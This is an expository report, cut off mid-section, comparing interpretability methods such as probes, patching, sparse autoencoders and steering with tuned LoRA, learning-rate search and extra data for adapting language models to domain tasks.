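# Practical value of interpretability methods for adapting language models to domain tasks

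## The question, the methods and what a fair comparison needs

Language models first learn from very large, general collections of text. Organisations then adapt them to narrower work, such as drafting clinic notes, answering tax questions or translating into a language with little written material. Interpretability is the study of how these models work internally, including how they represent their input and which of their parts produce a given answer. Interpretability researchers have mostly pursued scientific and safety questions. Finding out whether their methods also help people adapt models to a domain requires comparing them with the ordinary ways of doing so.

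Suppose a hospital group has adapted an open model to draft clinic notes from recorded consultations. The drafts read well, but when a patient mentions a drug allergy, one draft in eight leaves it out. The team has a month and a fixed computing budget to fix this. It could pay clinicians to write more example notes, or rerun the training with other settings. Or it could study the model's internals to find where the model represents an allergy and why that information doesn't reach the note, then change something there. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) reviews many ways to use conventional methods like the first two well in medicine, law, finance and low-resource languages, so there are strong alternatives to spending the month on the internals.

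### Fine-tuning, LoRA and their settings

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on examples of the target task. In the hospital case, each example pairs a transcript with a clinician's written note. Training compares the model's predicted words with the clinician's and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, to make the clinician's words more likely. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Szep and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on few examples can cause overfitting, where the model memorises the examples and does badly on new ones, and catastrophic forgetting, where it loses abilities it had before.

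Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual cheaper form. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W and trained a small correction beside it. For an input vector x, the layer then computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them back to full width. The rank r sets how many parameters LoRA trains, and the constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the developer can add the correction into W, so the model runs as fast as it did before.

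The clinical-notes task has a precedent in *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), which describes LoRA training of Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B. It uses r = 8 and α = 32, so the correction is multiplied by α/r = 4. An attention matrix in that model is 5,120 by 5,120, or 26.2 million weights. The LoRA matrices A and B together have 81,920 weights, about 0.3 percent of that number.

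Rank, α, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the data) are hyperparameters, which are training settings that the developer chooses and the model does not learn. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, usually matters most. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide from an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, the right learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the one for full fine-tuning, and people often reuse the full fine-tuning rate by mistake. Sources disagree on whether the best learning rate depends on rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it is roughly independent of rank, while *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* starts from the observation that it changes with rank.

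The developer also chooses which matrices get a correction. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on all weight matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters. The clinical-notes project applied LoRA only to the attention blocks. A hospital team that copied this setup could therefore try a simple change, applying LoRA to all weight matrices, before using interpretability methods.

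### What interpretability methods measure and change

As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to a running vector. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this additive structure lets researchers split the final output into contributions from individual components. A component here is any part that a developer can train or freeze separately, such as one attention head or one weight matrix.

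A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to test what information they contain. The hospital team could label a thousand transcripts by whether the patient reports an allergy, record the activations at each layer, and fit one linear classifier per layer. Success at layer 20 would show that the information is present there, but the model may not use it when writing the note. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues rate the causal evidence from probes as weak.

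Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher replaces the activation with one from another input and measures the effect on the output. In a 2022 experiment described in the survey, Meng and colleagues studied how a model links the Space Needle with Seattle. They added noise to the words "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" dropped. Then they copied activations from the undisturbed run into the disturbed one, one location at a time. The probability recovered when they restored early feed-forward blocks on the words "Space Needle" or later attention blocks on the last token. In the hospital case, the team could patch between two transcripts that differ only in the allergy.

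Localization means identifying the components that a model uses for a task. A circuit is a small subset of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-2-Medium, an early OpenAI model, which uses a sparse set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks to complete "The official language of France is" with "French". They caution that a circuit depends on the chosen task, metric and pair of contrasting inputs.

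The search can take a lot of compute, because patching needs a separate run of the model for every replacement. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 heads and feed-forward blocks, 239,616 single neurons in the feed-forward blocks, and 425,984 learned features (described next). On a hundred examples, patching each head and block once takes 23,400 runs, and patching each learned feature would take more than 42 million. Researchers therefore tend to estimate the effects from gradients, which needs only a few passes, and confirm the leading candidates by patching.

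Those learned features come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. On the usual account a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to read. An SAE is a separate network, trained to rewrite each activation as a few active features out of many. It turns the activation x into a long list of feature strengths a, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list, and trains to minimise

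‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label, for instance "drug allergy". The label is a guess. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), the researchers took 40 features of Gemma-2-2B that had looked like candidates for reasoning and found no genuine one among them. They put 36 down, with high confidence, to confounds such as formal sentence structure.

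Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A common recipe averages the activations over texts that show a wanted trait, subtracts the average over texts that lack it, and adds a multiple of the difference at some layer. Steering can have clear side effects. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports that turning up the features for surprise raised the score for "surprise" until it overtook the correct answer on texts about other emotions, and F1 on those emotions fell. F1, given out of 1 or 100, combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The researchers then trained a separate multiplier for each selected feature, an average of only 251 numbers per model.

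### Four places where interpretability can enter

Developers can use interpretability findings at four stages of adapting a model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, distinguishes selecting training data, predicting and diagnosing what an update does, and editing activations in a running model, since success at one stage is little evidence of success at another. This report adds a fourth stage, choosing which components to train.

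**Which components to train.** The team finds the components involved in the task, fine-tunes them and freezes the rest. Zhang and colleagues write this as an update θ + M⊙Δθ, where θ is the original weights, Δθ is the change, and M is a mask that is zero for every weight that must stay fixed. Training minimises the error on the target task plus a penalty for disturbing other behaviour. From their reading of the literature, they conclude that such sparse fine-tuning often matches full fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues report that methods that train a chosen subset of the original weights usually do worse than methods that add new parameters, such as adapters and LoRA. The two judgements are compatible because the first compares sparse fine-tuning with full fine-tuning and the second compares it with methods that add parameters. For a team that would otherwise use LoRA, the relevant comparison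 is with LoRA.

Some methods use an interpretability finding to choose **which activations to edit**. The finding identifies the layer, component or direction in activation space to change. These methods include steering and representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains small edits to activations while all weights stay frozen.

To choose training data, a developer can rank candidate examples by the features they activate in the model. The hospital team might look for transcripts that activate similar features to the ones where the model left out the allergy, and send those to the clinicians first.

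Interpretability methods can help diagnose a model's output. A probe could flag draft notes that omit an allergy represented in the model's activations. Patching can reveal a dependence that isn't visible in the output. In a study by Ahsan and colleagues, described by Zhang and colleagues, inserting a male-associated activation while a model processed a patient description changed its answer on depression risk from yes to no. Such diagnoses are hard to grade because nobody knows the true mechanism in a real model. *Pando* (2026) addressed this by using LoRA to train 720 copies of a small model, each to follow a known decision rule over ten input fields, so that a diagnosis can be checked against the rule.

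### Practical value as a gain over the best alternative

For a team with a budget, an interpretability method has practical value to the extent that it beats the best alternative at equal cost. Suppose the hospital team finds the parts of the model that handle allergies, fine-tunes a few attention heads, and cuts the share of missed allergies from 12.5 percent to 8 percent. If a new search over learning rates would have cut it to 7 percent for the same money, the month spent on the model's internals left the team one percentage point worse off than the search would have.

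Orgad, Barez and colleagues (May 2026) argue for a similar standard across the whole field in their position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. By this definition, a team that finds an allergy circuit and then collects more allergy examples, as it had already planned to, has not acted on the finding.

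Orgad and colleagues grade work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence supports the action's usefulness. "The allergy information seems to fade in the upper layers" scores low on both. "Train heads 3 and 7 of layer 22 and freeze the rest" is concrete, but it is unvalidated until tests on new consultations show that the model omits fewer allergies. They rate ReFT, which grew out of interpretability findings, high on both.

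Their main complaint about current practice is that researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want the baselines to include prompting and fine-tuning, with ordinary metrics such as accuracy, and they define a method's value as what it adds over simpler methods that need no understanding of mechanism. They point to AxBench, a steering benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. They also want findings to generalise across seeds, inputs and models, and interventions to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

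The evaluation framework that Zhang and colleagues propose falls short of this. It sensibly pairs a main metric with a check for side effects in each of three settings (mathematical reasoning, safety and factual knowledge). But the comparison they outline applies different steering methods to the same localized features, so it would show which method is best but not whether a team should use steering at all.

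One can object that this standard is too narrow for a young science. The researcher David Bau has defended curiosity-driven work because nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value, and reply that they want actionability to be a yardstick for the field, not a requirement that every paper must meet at once. They cite an early account of feed-forward layers as a kind of key-value memory, which recommended no action but which methods for editing facts in models later built on. They also cite work on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue patterns from its prompt, which influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. These gains benefit the field at large, but a hospital team planning next month's work cannot count on them. Orgad and colleagues concede that, for practitioners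 who want better models, many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that the methods outperform the alternatives with little extra effort.

A score also doesn't measure everything a method requires. Most of these methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, so they can't be used on models that a company offers only through an interface. They also need staff who know the specialised tools.

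### The controls that such a comparison requires

A fair comparison first needs a tuned baseline. Without one, an apparent gain from interpretability may only make up for a bad learning rate or a clumsy prompt, and untuned baselines have misled researchers before, as the next section describes. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse an experiment that shows how much the prompt alone can matter. Li and colleagues had amplified a circuit for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B and scored the model on short film reviews under four different prompts. The intervention raised F1 from 45.29 to 82.48 under the weakest prompt, a gain of 37.19 points, but only from 86.43 to 89.39 under the strongest, a gain of 2.96. The strongest prompt without the intervention therefore scored higher than the weakest prompt with it, and a paper that reported only the weakest prompt would have made the intervention look far more useful.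 The gain may shrink because a model that already scores 86 has less room to improve, but other differences between the prompts could matter too, and the experiment does not establish the cause.

A random-selection control repeats the experiment with the same number of components, features or examples, chosen at random. It shows whether a benefit depends on which ones are chosen or only on using fewer of them. For example, training five percent of a model may reduce overfitting whichever five percent it is, and if a random five percent does as well, the localization contributed nothing. For steering, the equivalent control is a random direction of the same length. One reason to use such controls is that, in tests cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAEs on models with randomised weights got aggregate interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs on trained models. In those settings, the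 scores did not distinguish learned computation from structure that exists without training.

A fair comparison gives each method the same data and compute, so that none wins because it received more. For an interpretability method, the total has to include the labels for its probes, the runs for its patching and the training of any SAE. The methods also need the same information. In another study that the SAE survey covers, Giannetti and colleagues repaired wrong answers on about 255 selected hard cases per model by adjusting SAE features towards the correct answer, which the procedure received in advance. This shows that a repair exists, but the result is not comparable to the success rate of a method that has to find errors unaided.

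A fair comparison repeats training with several seeds to reduce the effect of chance. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of A and the order of the examples, and two runs that differ only in the seed can produce quite different scores. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, Hu and colleagues report 87.4 ± 2.5 for LoRA on RoBERTa-large and 86.6 for full fine-tuning, so the spread is about three times the difference. The 2.96-point gain in the sentiment experiment is an average of three runs, but Lamsiyah and colleagues give no spread, so we can't tell from those numbers how reliable the gain is.

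Held-out domain data means test cases used neither in training nor in the search for an intervention point. It rules out memorisation and prevents a team from fitting its method to the test set, as it would by trying 26 layers and five steering strengths and reporting the best of the 130 test results. The baseline's hyperparameters also need to be chosen without the test set. Public benchmarks carry a further risk, since Szep and colleagues warn that overlap between a model's original training text and the test set can inflate results unnoticed. Fresh consultations from the hospital's own clinics would be a safer test than a published set of notes.

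The last control is to test the adapted model on tasks outside the domain and compare it with the original, to check whether it has lost general ability. Even small changes need this check, since Zhang and colleagues cite work in which altering very few neurons substantially degraded a model's overall language performance. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, and that LoRA's forgetting comes largely from a few new directions in the weight matrices. When the researchers scaled those directions down after training, the model recovered much of its fit to general text with little loss on the new task. Researchers who claim that an interpretability method preserves general ability should therefore compare it with LoRA on that measure, because full fine-tuning is easier to beat.

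Lamsiyah and colleagues sort the evidence for control over a task in much the same spirit. A few selected successes are weak evidence. An improvement over a baseline, with other abilities assessed, is moderate. Stronger evidence needs matched baselines both for the way of choosing features and for the way of controlling the model, along with tests of robustness, side effects and persistence. What a matched baseline looks like depends on where interpretability enters:

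| Entry point | Ordinary rival | Random-selection control |
|---|---|---|
| Components to train | Tuned LoRA on all weight matrices | The same number of components, drawn at random |
| Activations to edit | A better prompt, or a small LoRA | A random direction of the same length |
| Data to train on | All the data, or a simple filter on the text | The same number of examples, drawn at random |
| Reading or diagnosing the result | A classifier that sees only the transcript and the draft | The same number of features, drawn at random |

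SAEs also compete with other interpretability methods. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe on the original activations. For control, they advise trying directions computed straight from those activations before training an SAE. They think an SAE is easier to justify when a team will reuse its features across many questions or does not yet know what it is looking for. The hospital team knows what it is looking for, so it would start with the probe.

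## What hyperparameter tuning and more data achieve on their own

Recent experiments give a fair idea of how much the hospital team could gain from better training settings and from more example notes.

### Gains over LoRA that disappear with tuning

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA meant to give better results with a similar number of trained parameters. Some start the matrices A and B from different values, while others change how the layer combines them or how the optimiser updates them. The reported gains are large. On Meta's Llama models, the PiSSA paper reports about 10 percent higher accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The DoRA paper reports a gain of 37.2 percent on commonsense reasoning, and the LoFT paper reports a further 40 percent over DoRA.

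*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains remain after hyperparameter tuning. The study compared plain LoRA with nine variants on four open models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, commonsense reasoning, programming and instruction following. Each method was tried with up to 16 learning rates, four for every tenfold increase. For selected models and tasks, the study also varied the batch size from 16 to 512, the rank from 4 to 256, and the length of training.

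When each method used its own best learning rate, all of them performed almost equally well. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the best of the ten methods beat the worst by 0.84 percentage points. The researchers compared five methods on the larger Llama-2 models, where the gap between best and worst was 0.43 points for mathematics and 1.75 for programming on the 7B model, and 1.81 for mathematics on the 13B model. The widest gap they report is 2.15 points, for programming with Gemma-3-1B at rank 4.

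The order of the methods also changed with the rank. On mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, but led by 0.33 points at rank 256. The researchers compared all ten methods on only two combinations of model and task, so the evidence is weaker for some variants. For instruction following, they tested only LoRA and DoRA, and LoRA's best score was slightly higher (28.20 against 27.42 percent).

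### How one learning rate can create a gain

Lee and colleagues' results for PiSSA show how a comparison at a single setting can mislead. Plain LoRA starts with B at zero, whereas PiSSA fills both matrices with the strongest components of the original weight matrix and subtracts their product from the frozen weights, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. The table shows accuracy on mathematics for Gemma-3-1B at rank 128 and batch size 64, averaged over three runs.

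| Learning rate | Plain LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.23 | 18.11 | +4.88 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Each at its best rate | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

PiSSA raises accuracy by 4.88 points, or more than a third, at a learning rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ but lowers it by 4.30 points at 1.1 × 10⁻³, so a researcher who tried only one of these rates could conclude that it helps or that it hurts. With each method at its best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points, which is well within the noise, since both averages have a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points.

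Comparing methods at a single learning rate can produce much larger misleading gains. On Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³, PiSSA still scored 27.83 percent on mathematics and 26.90 percent on programming, while every other method fell to almost zero on at least one of the two. A paper that reported only that setting could show a gain of about 27 points, although the methods scored almost the same at their best learning rates.

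The explanation that Lee and colleagues offer is the curvature of the loss, which is the training error as a function of the weights. Take a single weight θ with the loss ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. A rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step, and a much smaller rate only creeps towards it. With a rate above 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training diverges. A real model has many directions with different curvatures, and the steepest one limits the learning rate. This gives

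η* ∝ 1/λmax

where η* is the best learning rate and λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature in all directions.

The researchers estimated λmax at the start of training for one type of attention matrix in Qwen3-0.6B. PiSSA's λmax was about ten times that of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was about a tenth. For LoRA-GA, a variant that sets A and B from the task's gradients, λmax was up to a hundred times higher than for plain LoRA, but the best learning rate was only about 18 times lower. The measurements therefore support a link between higher λmax and a lower best learning rate better than they support an exact inverse proportion. They also cover only variants that change the starting values, so they do not explain the best learning rates of DoRA or LoFT.

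Plain LoRA may also do badly at low learning rates because of how its gradients depend on its two matrices, A and B. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradients of both, and the gradient for A is proportional to B. Since B starts at zero, A does not move in the first step, and with a small learning rate it moves very little for some time afterwards. A variant that starts with both matrices nonzero avoids this delay, so it looks better if the experimenter sets the rate too low for plain LoRA.

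### How common the problem is

Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers that proposed LoRA variants and used plain LoRA as a baseline. Of these, 46 kept the baseline's learning rate fixed or tried fewer than three values. Only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank together. The audit covers only experiments on text-generating models, so a paper that tuned only on an older classification model counts as untuned. Some papers also described their settings too vaguely to classify with confidence. Even so, readers should assume that a reported gain over LoRA came from a comparison with an untuned baseline unless the paper shows otherwise.

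Other parts of machine learning have had the same problem. Lee and colleagues cite Melis and colleagues, who found that two published improvements to the LSTM, a standard network for language before the transformer, came from more careful tuning. In a fair comparison, the standard LSTM did best. In text classification, Lin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could compete with methods built on BERT, an early transformer, and sometimes clearly beat them.

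More than 3,000 experiments by He and colleagues, covering 20 variants and 22 tasks in language and image classification, also support the finding on LoRA. All the methods were much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other hyperparameters, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Lee and colleagues mention a possible exception, LoRA-One, whose developers swept the learning rate widely and still reported a gain of about 2 percent on Llama.

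These experiments show that a published gain over LoRA can be illusory, but none of them tests an interpretability method, so they cannot show that any particular method's gain is illusory. Lee and colleagues suspect that low-rank changes to the weights are close to their limit, so they name representation fine-tuning as a promising direction, but they have not tested it.

The curvature argument is a reason for care when comparing interpretability methods with LoRA. A method that trains only a few attention heads, or that edits activations instead of weights, changes which parameters the optimiser adjusts, so its best learning rate may differ from LoRA's. Using one fixed learning rate for both, as can happen in work on localization, may bias the comparison towards either method.

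The practical advice for a team with a limited budget is to search over the learning rate first. When Lee and colleagues held PiSSA's learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and varied only the batch size, the best accuracy was 16.1 percent. When they held the batch size at 16, 64 or 128 and varied the learning rate, the best accuracy was about 20.6 percent each time. The best learning rate rises with the batch size, and batches of 256 or more lowered the best score that LoRA and PiSSA could reach. At four rates per tenfold increase, the hospital team can search from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ in eight training runs, and an interpretability method would have to beat the best of those runs.

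### A tuned baseline in finance

Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, give an example of such a baseline in a domain task. They trained Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event, such as a credit rating change or a cyberattack. The larger Qwen3-32B labeled the 200,000 training headlines, so accuracy here means agreement with that model rather than with a human expert.

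The researchers first trained with LoRA on the labels alone, searching over α, the learning rate and other optimiser settings in 432 training runs. They kept a configuration only if it beat the original model on every measure, including three tests of general ability. Of the five configurations that passed, four used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, at the low end of the search, and four used α = 8.

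They then asked whether the larger model's written reasoning would help. These reasoning traces average 474 tokens per headline, so they contain far more text to learn from than a label of a few words. The training loss became

L = λ·L_label + (1 − λ)·L_trace

where λ here is a weight between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with curvature. A low λ puts most of the emphasis on imitating the reasoning. The table shows one of the five configurations, averaged over three seeds.

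| Model | Accuracy of written answer (%) | Ranking accuracy (%) | Brier score (lower is better) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.3 | 52.6 | 0.860 | 62.2 |
| LoRA on labels only | 80.7 | 84.1 | 0.245 | 62.8 |
| With traces, λ = 0.1 | 82.0 | 72.3 | 0.405 | 62.5 |
| With traces, λ = 0.9 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 0.475 | 63.6 |

Ranking accuracy is how often the model gives the correct label a higher probability than any of the other 34. The Brier score measures the squared error of those probabilities. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

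Training on labels alone improved the written answers by 3.4 points and the probabilities by much more. Traces with λ = 0.1 improved the written answers by another 1.3 points but made the probabilities clearly worse. Part of that loss may come from the scoring, which places each label directly after the headline, without the reasoning the model has learned to write first. With λ = 0.9, the MMLU-Pro score rose by just under a point, but the results on headlines got worse.

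Ashkboos and colleagues also trained one LoRA for the traces and another for the labels, but this did no better than using a single LoRA. Shortening the traces to about a quarter of their length restored some of the quality the probabilities had lost.

The traces improved written answers by 4.7 points over the original model, but labels alone account for 3.4 of those points. If the researchers had compared the traces only with the original model, they could have attributed the whole gain to adding reasoning.

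### How far more data goes

Je and Raffel (2025) measured how much extra training examples help in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, including questions from medicine, law and banking. For each task, they drew random training sets of seven sizes and tested every model on the same test set. The table shows the median accuracy over the 30 tasks.

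| Training examples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy (%) | 49.2 | 67.0 | 70.2 | 78.4 | 81.6 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 93.7 |

The first 50 examples add 17.8 points. Going from 1,000 to 2,500 adds 5.1, and the next 2,500 add only 1.4. With two other seeds, that last step adds 1.4 and 0.9 points. Returns therefore flatten somewhere between 2,500 and 5,000 examples. Going to 10,000, which only half of the tasks have, raises the average by another 0.3 points.

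Results differed a lot between tasks. Training raised accuracy at spotting adverse drug events in medical statements from 47 to 95 percent, and much of the improvement came early. Accuracy at recognising invalid arguments rose from 48 to 99 percent, but small training sets helped little. On questions from a medical entrance exam, accuracy levelled off below the human score of 90 percent, even with 10,000 examples. A low starting score did not reliably predict how many examples a task needed.

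For these curves, Je and Raffel used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵, at every size and stopped training after at most 500 steps of 32 examples, which is about three passes through a set of 5,000. Longer or better-tuned training might have improved results on the largest sets. Most of the tasks also have short answers that are easy to mark. Clinic notes are longer and can go wrong in more ways, so a hospital team's curve may flatten at a different point.

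The team can estimate its own curve before paying for more notes. Je and Raffel take 32 labelled examples from the 10% of the data on which the model is least confident and compute each one's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the weights. They take the median cosine similarity between pairs of gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, the task usually needs little data. The measure had a rank correlation of 0.675 with how quickly the 30 tasks improved, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. Using it to estimate a task's data efficiency, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave an average error of 0.086.

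When accuracy levels off as training data grows, more examples of the same kind may help little, but better examples can still improve it. *CASTLE* (2026) used artificial examples to train a language model to rank search results. The model's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 86.9 percent between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, stayed there up to 20,000, and reached 88.4 percent at 50,000. The paper suggests that accuracy was limited by the quality and variety of the artificial data, not the amount.

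The training method can also cause a plateau. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) studied the same 35 types of financial event in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, using a version of Qwen3-32B cut to half its size. With LoRA, classification improved quickly and then levelled off. When they updated all the weights in the transformer layers and trained the model to match the original model's probabilities as well as its reasoning, classification kept improving over the whole range of data. They suggest that LoRA's small number of parameters had become the constraint. A team whose LoRA results have stopped improving could therefore try a higher rank or full fine-tuning before turning to interpretability.

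### Small datasets and lost general ability

Many domain teams have a few hundred examples at most, and the risk of overfitting is greatest with so little data. Je and Raffel guarded against it by setting aside up to a fifth of each training set as validation data and keeping the model version with the lowest validation error. With this precaution, even 50 examples helped on the typical task. But two runs on the same task with different random seeds typically differed by 2.8 points with 50 examples, compared with about one point with 5,000. If an interpretability method scores two points higher than fine-tuning on 50 examples, a single run of each can't show that the gain is real.

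*SpeakPay* (2026) shows the same uncertainty for a low-resource language. It used LoRA to adapt the speech recognition model Whisper to spoken payment commands in Nepali. The word error rate was 130 percent before training (it can exceed 100 because invented words count as errors). It fell to 74 percent with 50 recordings and 49 percent with 200, then rose to 54 percent with 300 and fell to 43 percent with all 403.

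The researchers conclude that returns diminish after 200 recordings and that the dataset is close to saturation, but this is uncertain because the lowest error came with the most data. The share of commands completed correctly did fall from 38.3 to 33.3 percent between 300 and 403 recordings. But all the reported shares are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests a test of 60 commands. If so, the fall amounts to three commands. For a team in this position, recording another few hundred commands is still a strong alternative to studying the model's internals.

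More data can also damage one ability while improving or preserving another. When Ghita and colleagues trained with LoRA on labels and reasoning together, classification accuracy levelled off as they added examples, but the quality of the model's probabilities peaked early and then declined, which a team measuring only accuracy would miss.

The evidence on whether fine-tuning reduces general ability is mixed, even for one dataset. Ghita and colleagues fine-tuned the full Qwen3-32B on 200,000 headlines and measured 57 to 59 percent on MMLU-Pro, against 65.5 percent for the base model. They describe this as no material damage, which seems generous for a loss of more than six points. However, the base model's score comes from Qwen's technical report, so differences in how the two groups ran the test may explain part of the drop.

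In their own tests, Ashkboos and colleagues found no loss on MMLU-Pro for their five label-only configurations of the smaller Qwen3-8B. But they had chosen those configurations partly for showing no loss, so the result shows that some settings avoid the loss without establishing that typical settings do. A search that scores general ability alongside the domain task can find such settings without knowledge of the model's internals.

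## Training only the components that interpretability identifies

A team could use knowledge of a model's internals to decide which parts to train. The hospital team would look for the attention heads and weight matrices that carry information about a patient's allergy into the note, fine-tune those, and freeze everything else. Zhang and colleagues describe the same order of steps for correcting facts in a model, which is to localize the parts that carry an association, intervene on them, and measure the side effects.

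Training only selected components is meant to improve a model's performance on a task while preserving its other abilities. The approach assumes that the task depends on a small share of the model's components, that researchers can find them before training starts, and that freezing everything else keeps the other abilities intact.

The argument also depends on the often unstated assumption that the components doing the task now are the ones worth changing. This could be false. The hospital's model may already have heads that detect allergies well, and the fix may be to change a later component that currently plays no part in the task. A search for the existing allergy circuit would miss that component, and the team would then freeze it.

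### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

An early test of this assumption concerned single facts. In the Space Needle experiment described earlier, Meng and colleagues used activation patching to argue that early and middle feed-forward layers store facts. They then built ROME, which replaces one fact by making a small change to one weight matrix in such a layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the patching result for a given fact predicts which layer is best for editing it.

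They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the correct answer's probability returns when a researcher restores the original activations:

effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the original prompt and 0.001 when noise is added to the name. If restoring one layer raised it to 0.60, that layer's effect would be 0.65, the fraction of the lost probability recovered. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

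The patching results barely predicted edit success. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8 percent.

Those percentages are less dramatic than they look because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for patching to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers with a cap on how far any single weight could change, and four other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left much more variance for patching to explain,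 but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Their explanation is that every layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers have written. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Patching shows where information sits during a run, whereas someone editing the model needs to know where a change has the most effect. Patching was still useful to them, because it helped establish that the last token of a subject's name matters, and ROME works better when it targets that token.

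The study covers short English prompts and two older models, and replacing one fact is a much smaller task than adapting a model to a domain. Other kinds of localization might do better. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the components that later extract it for the answer. It hypothesizes that edits to the lookup layers last longer, because editing only the extraction components leaves the fact in the model, where an adversary could find another way to extract it.

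Researchers also can't easily check whether a localization is right. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing it with another attribution method's output is circular, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* is a testbed for unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a model. Its designers decide which parameters will store some new knowledge before training the model on it, so they know the true location.

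### Three measures of how a circuit changes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the assumption for fine-tuning itself. They tracked circuits in two open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, through ten epochs of training. In their study, a component is a single weight matrix, such as an attention head's query matrix or a matrix in a feed-forward block.

Each run trains a target task together with a companion task that stands for the model's other abilities. The loss is

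L = L_target + λ·L_companion

with λ = 1. The five main target tasks are arithmetic, Boolean logic, choosing a pronoun, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. The companion is OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

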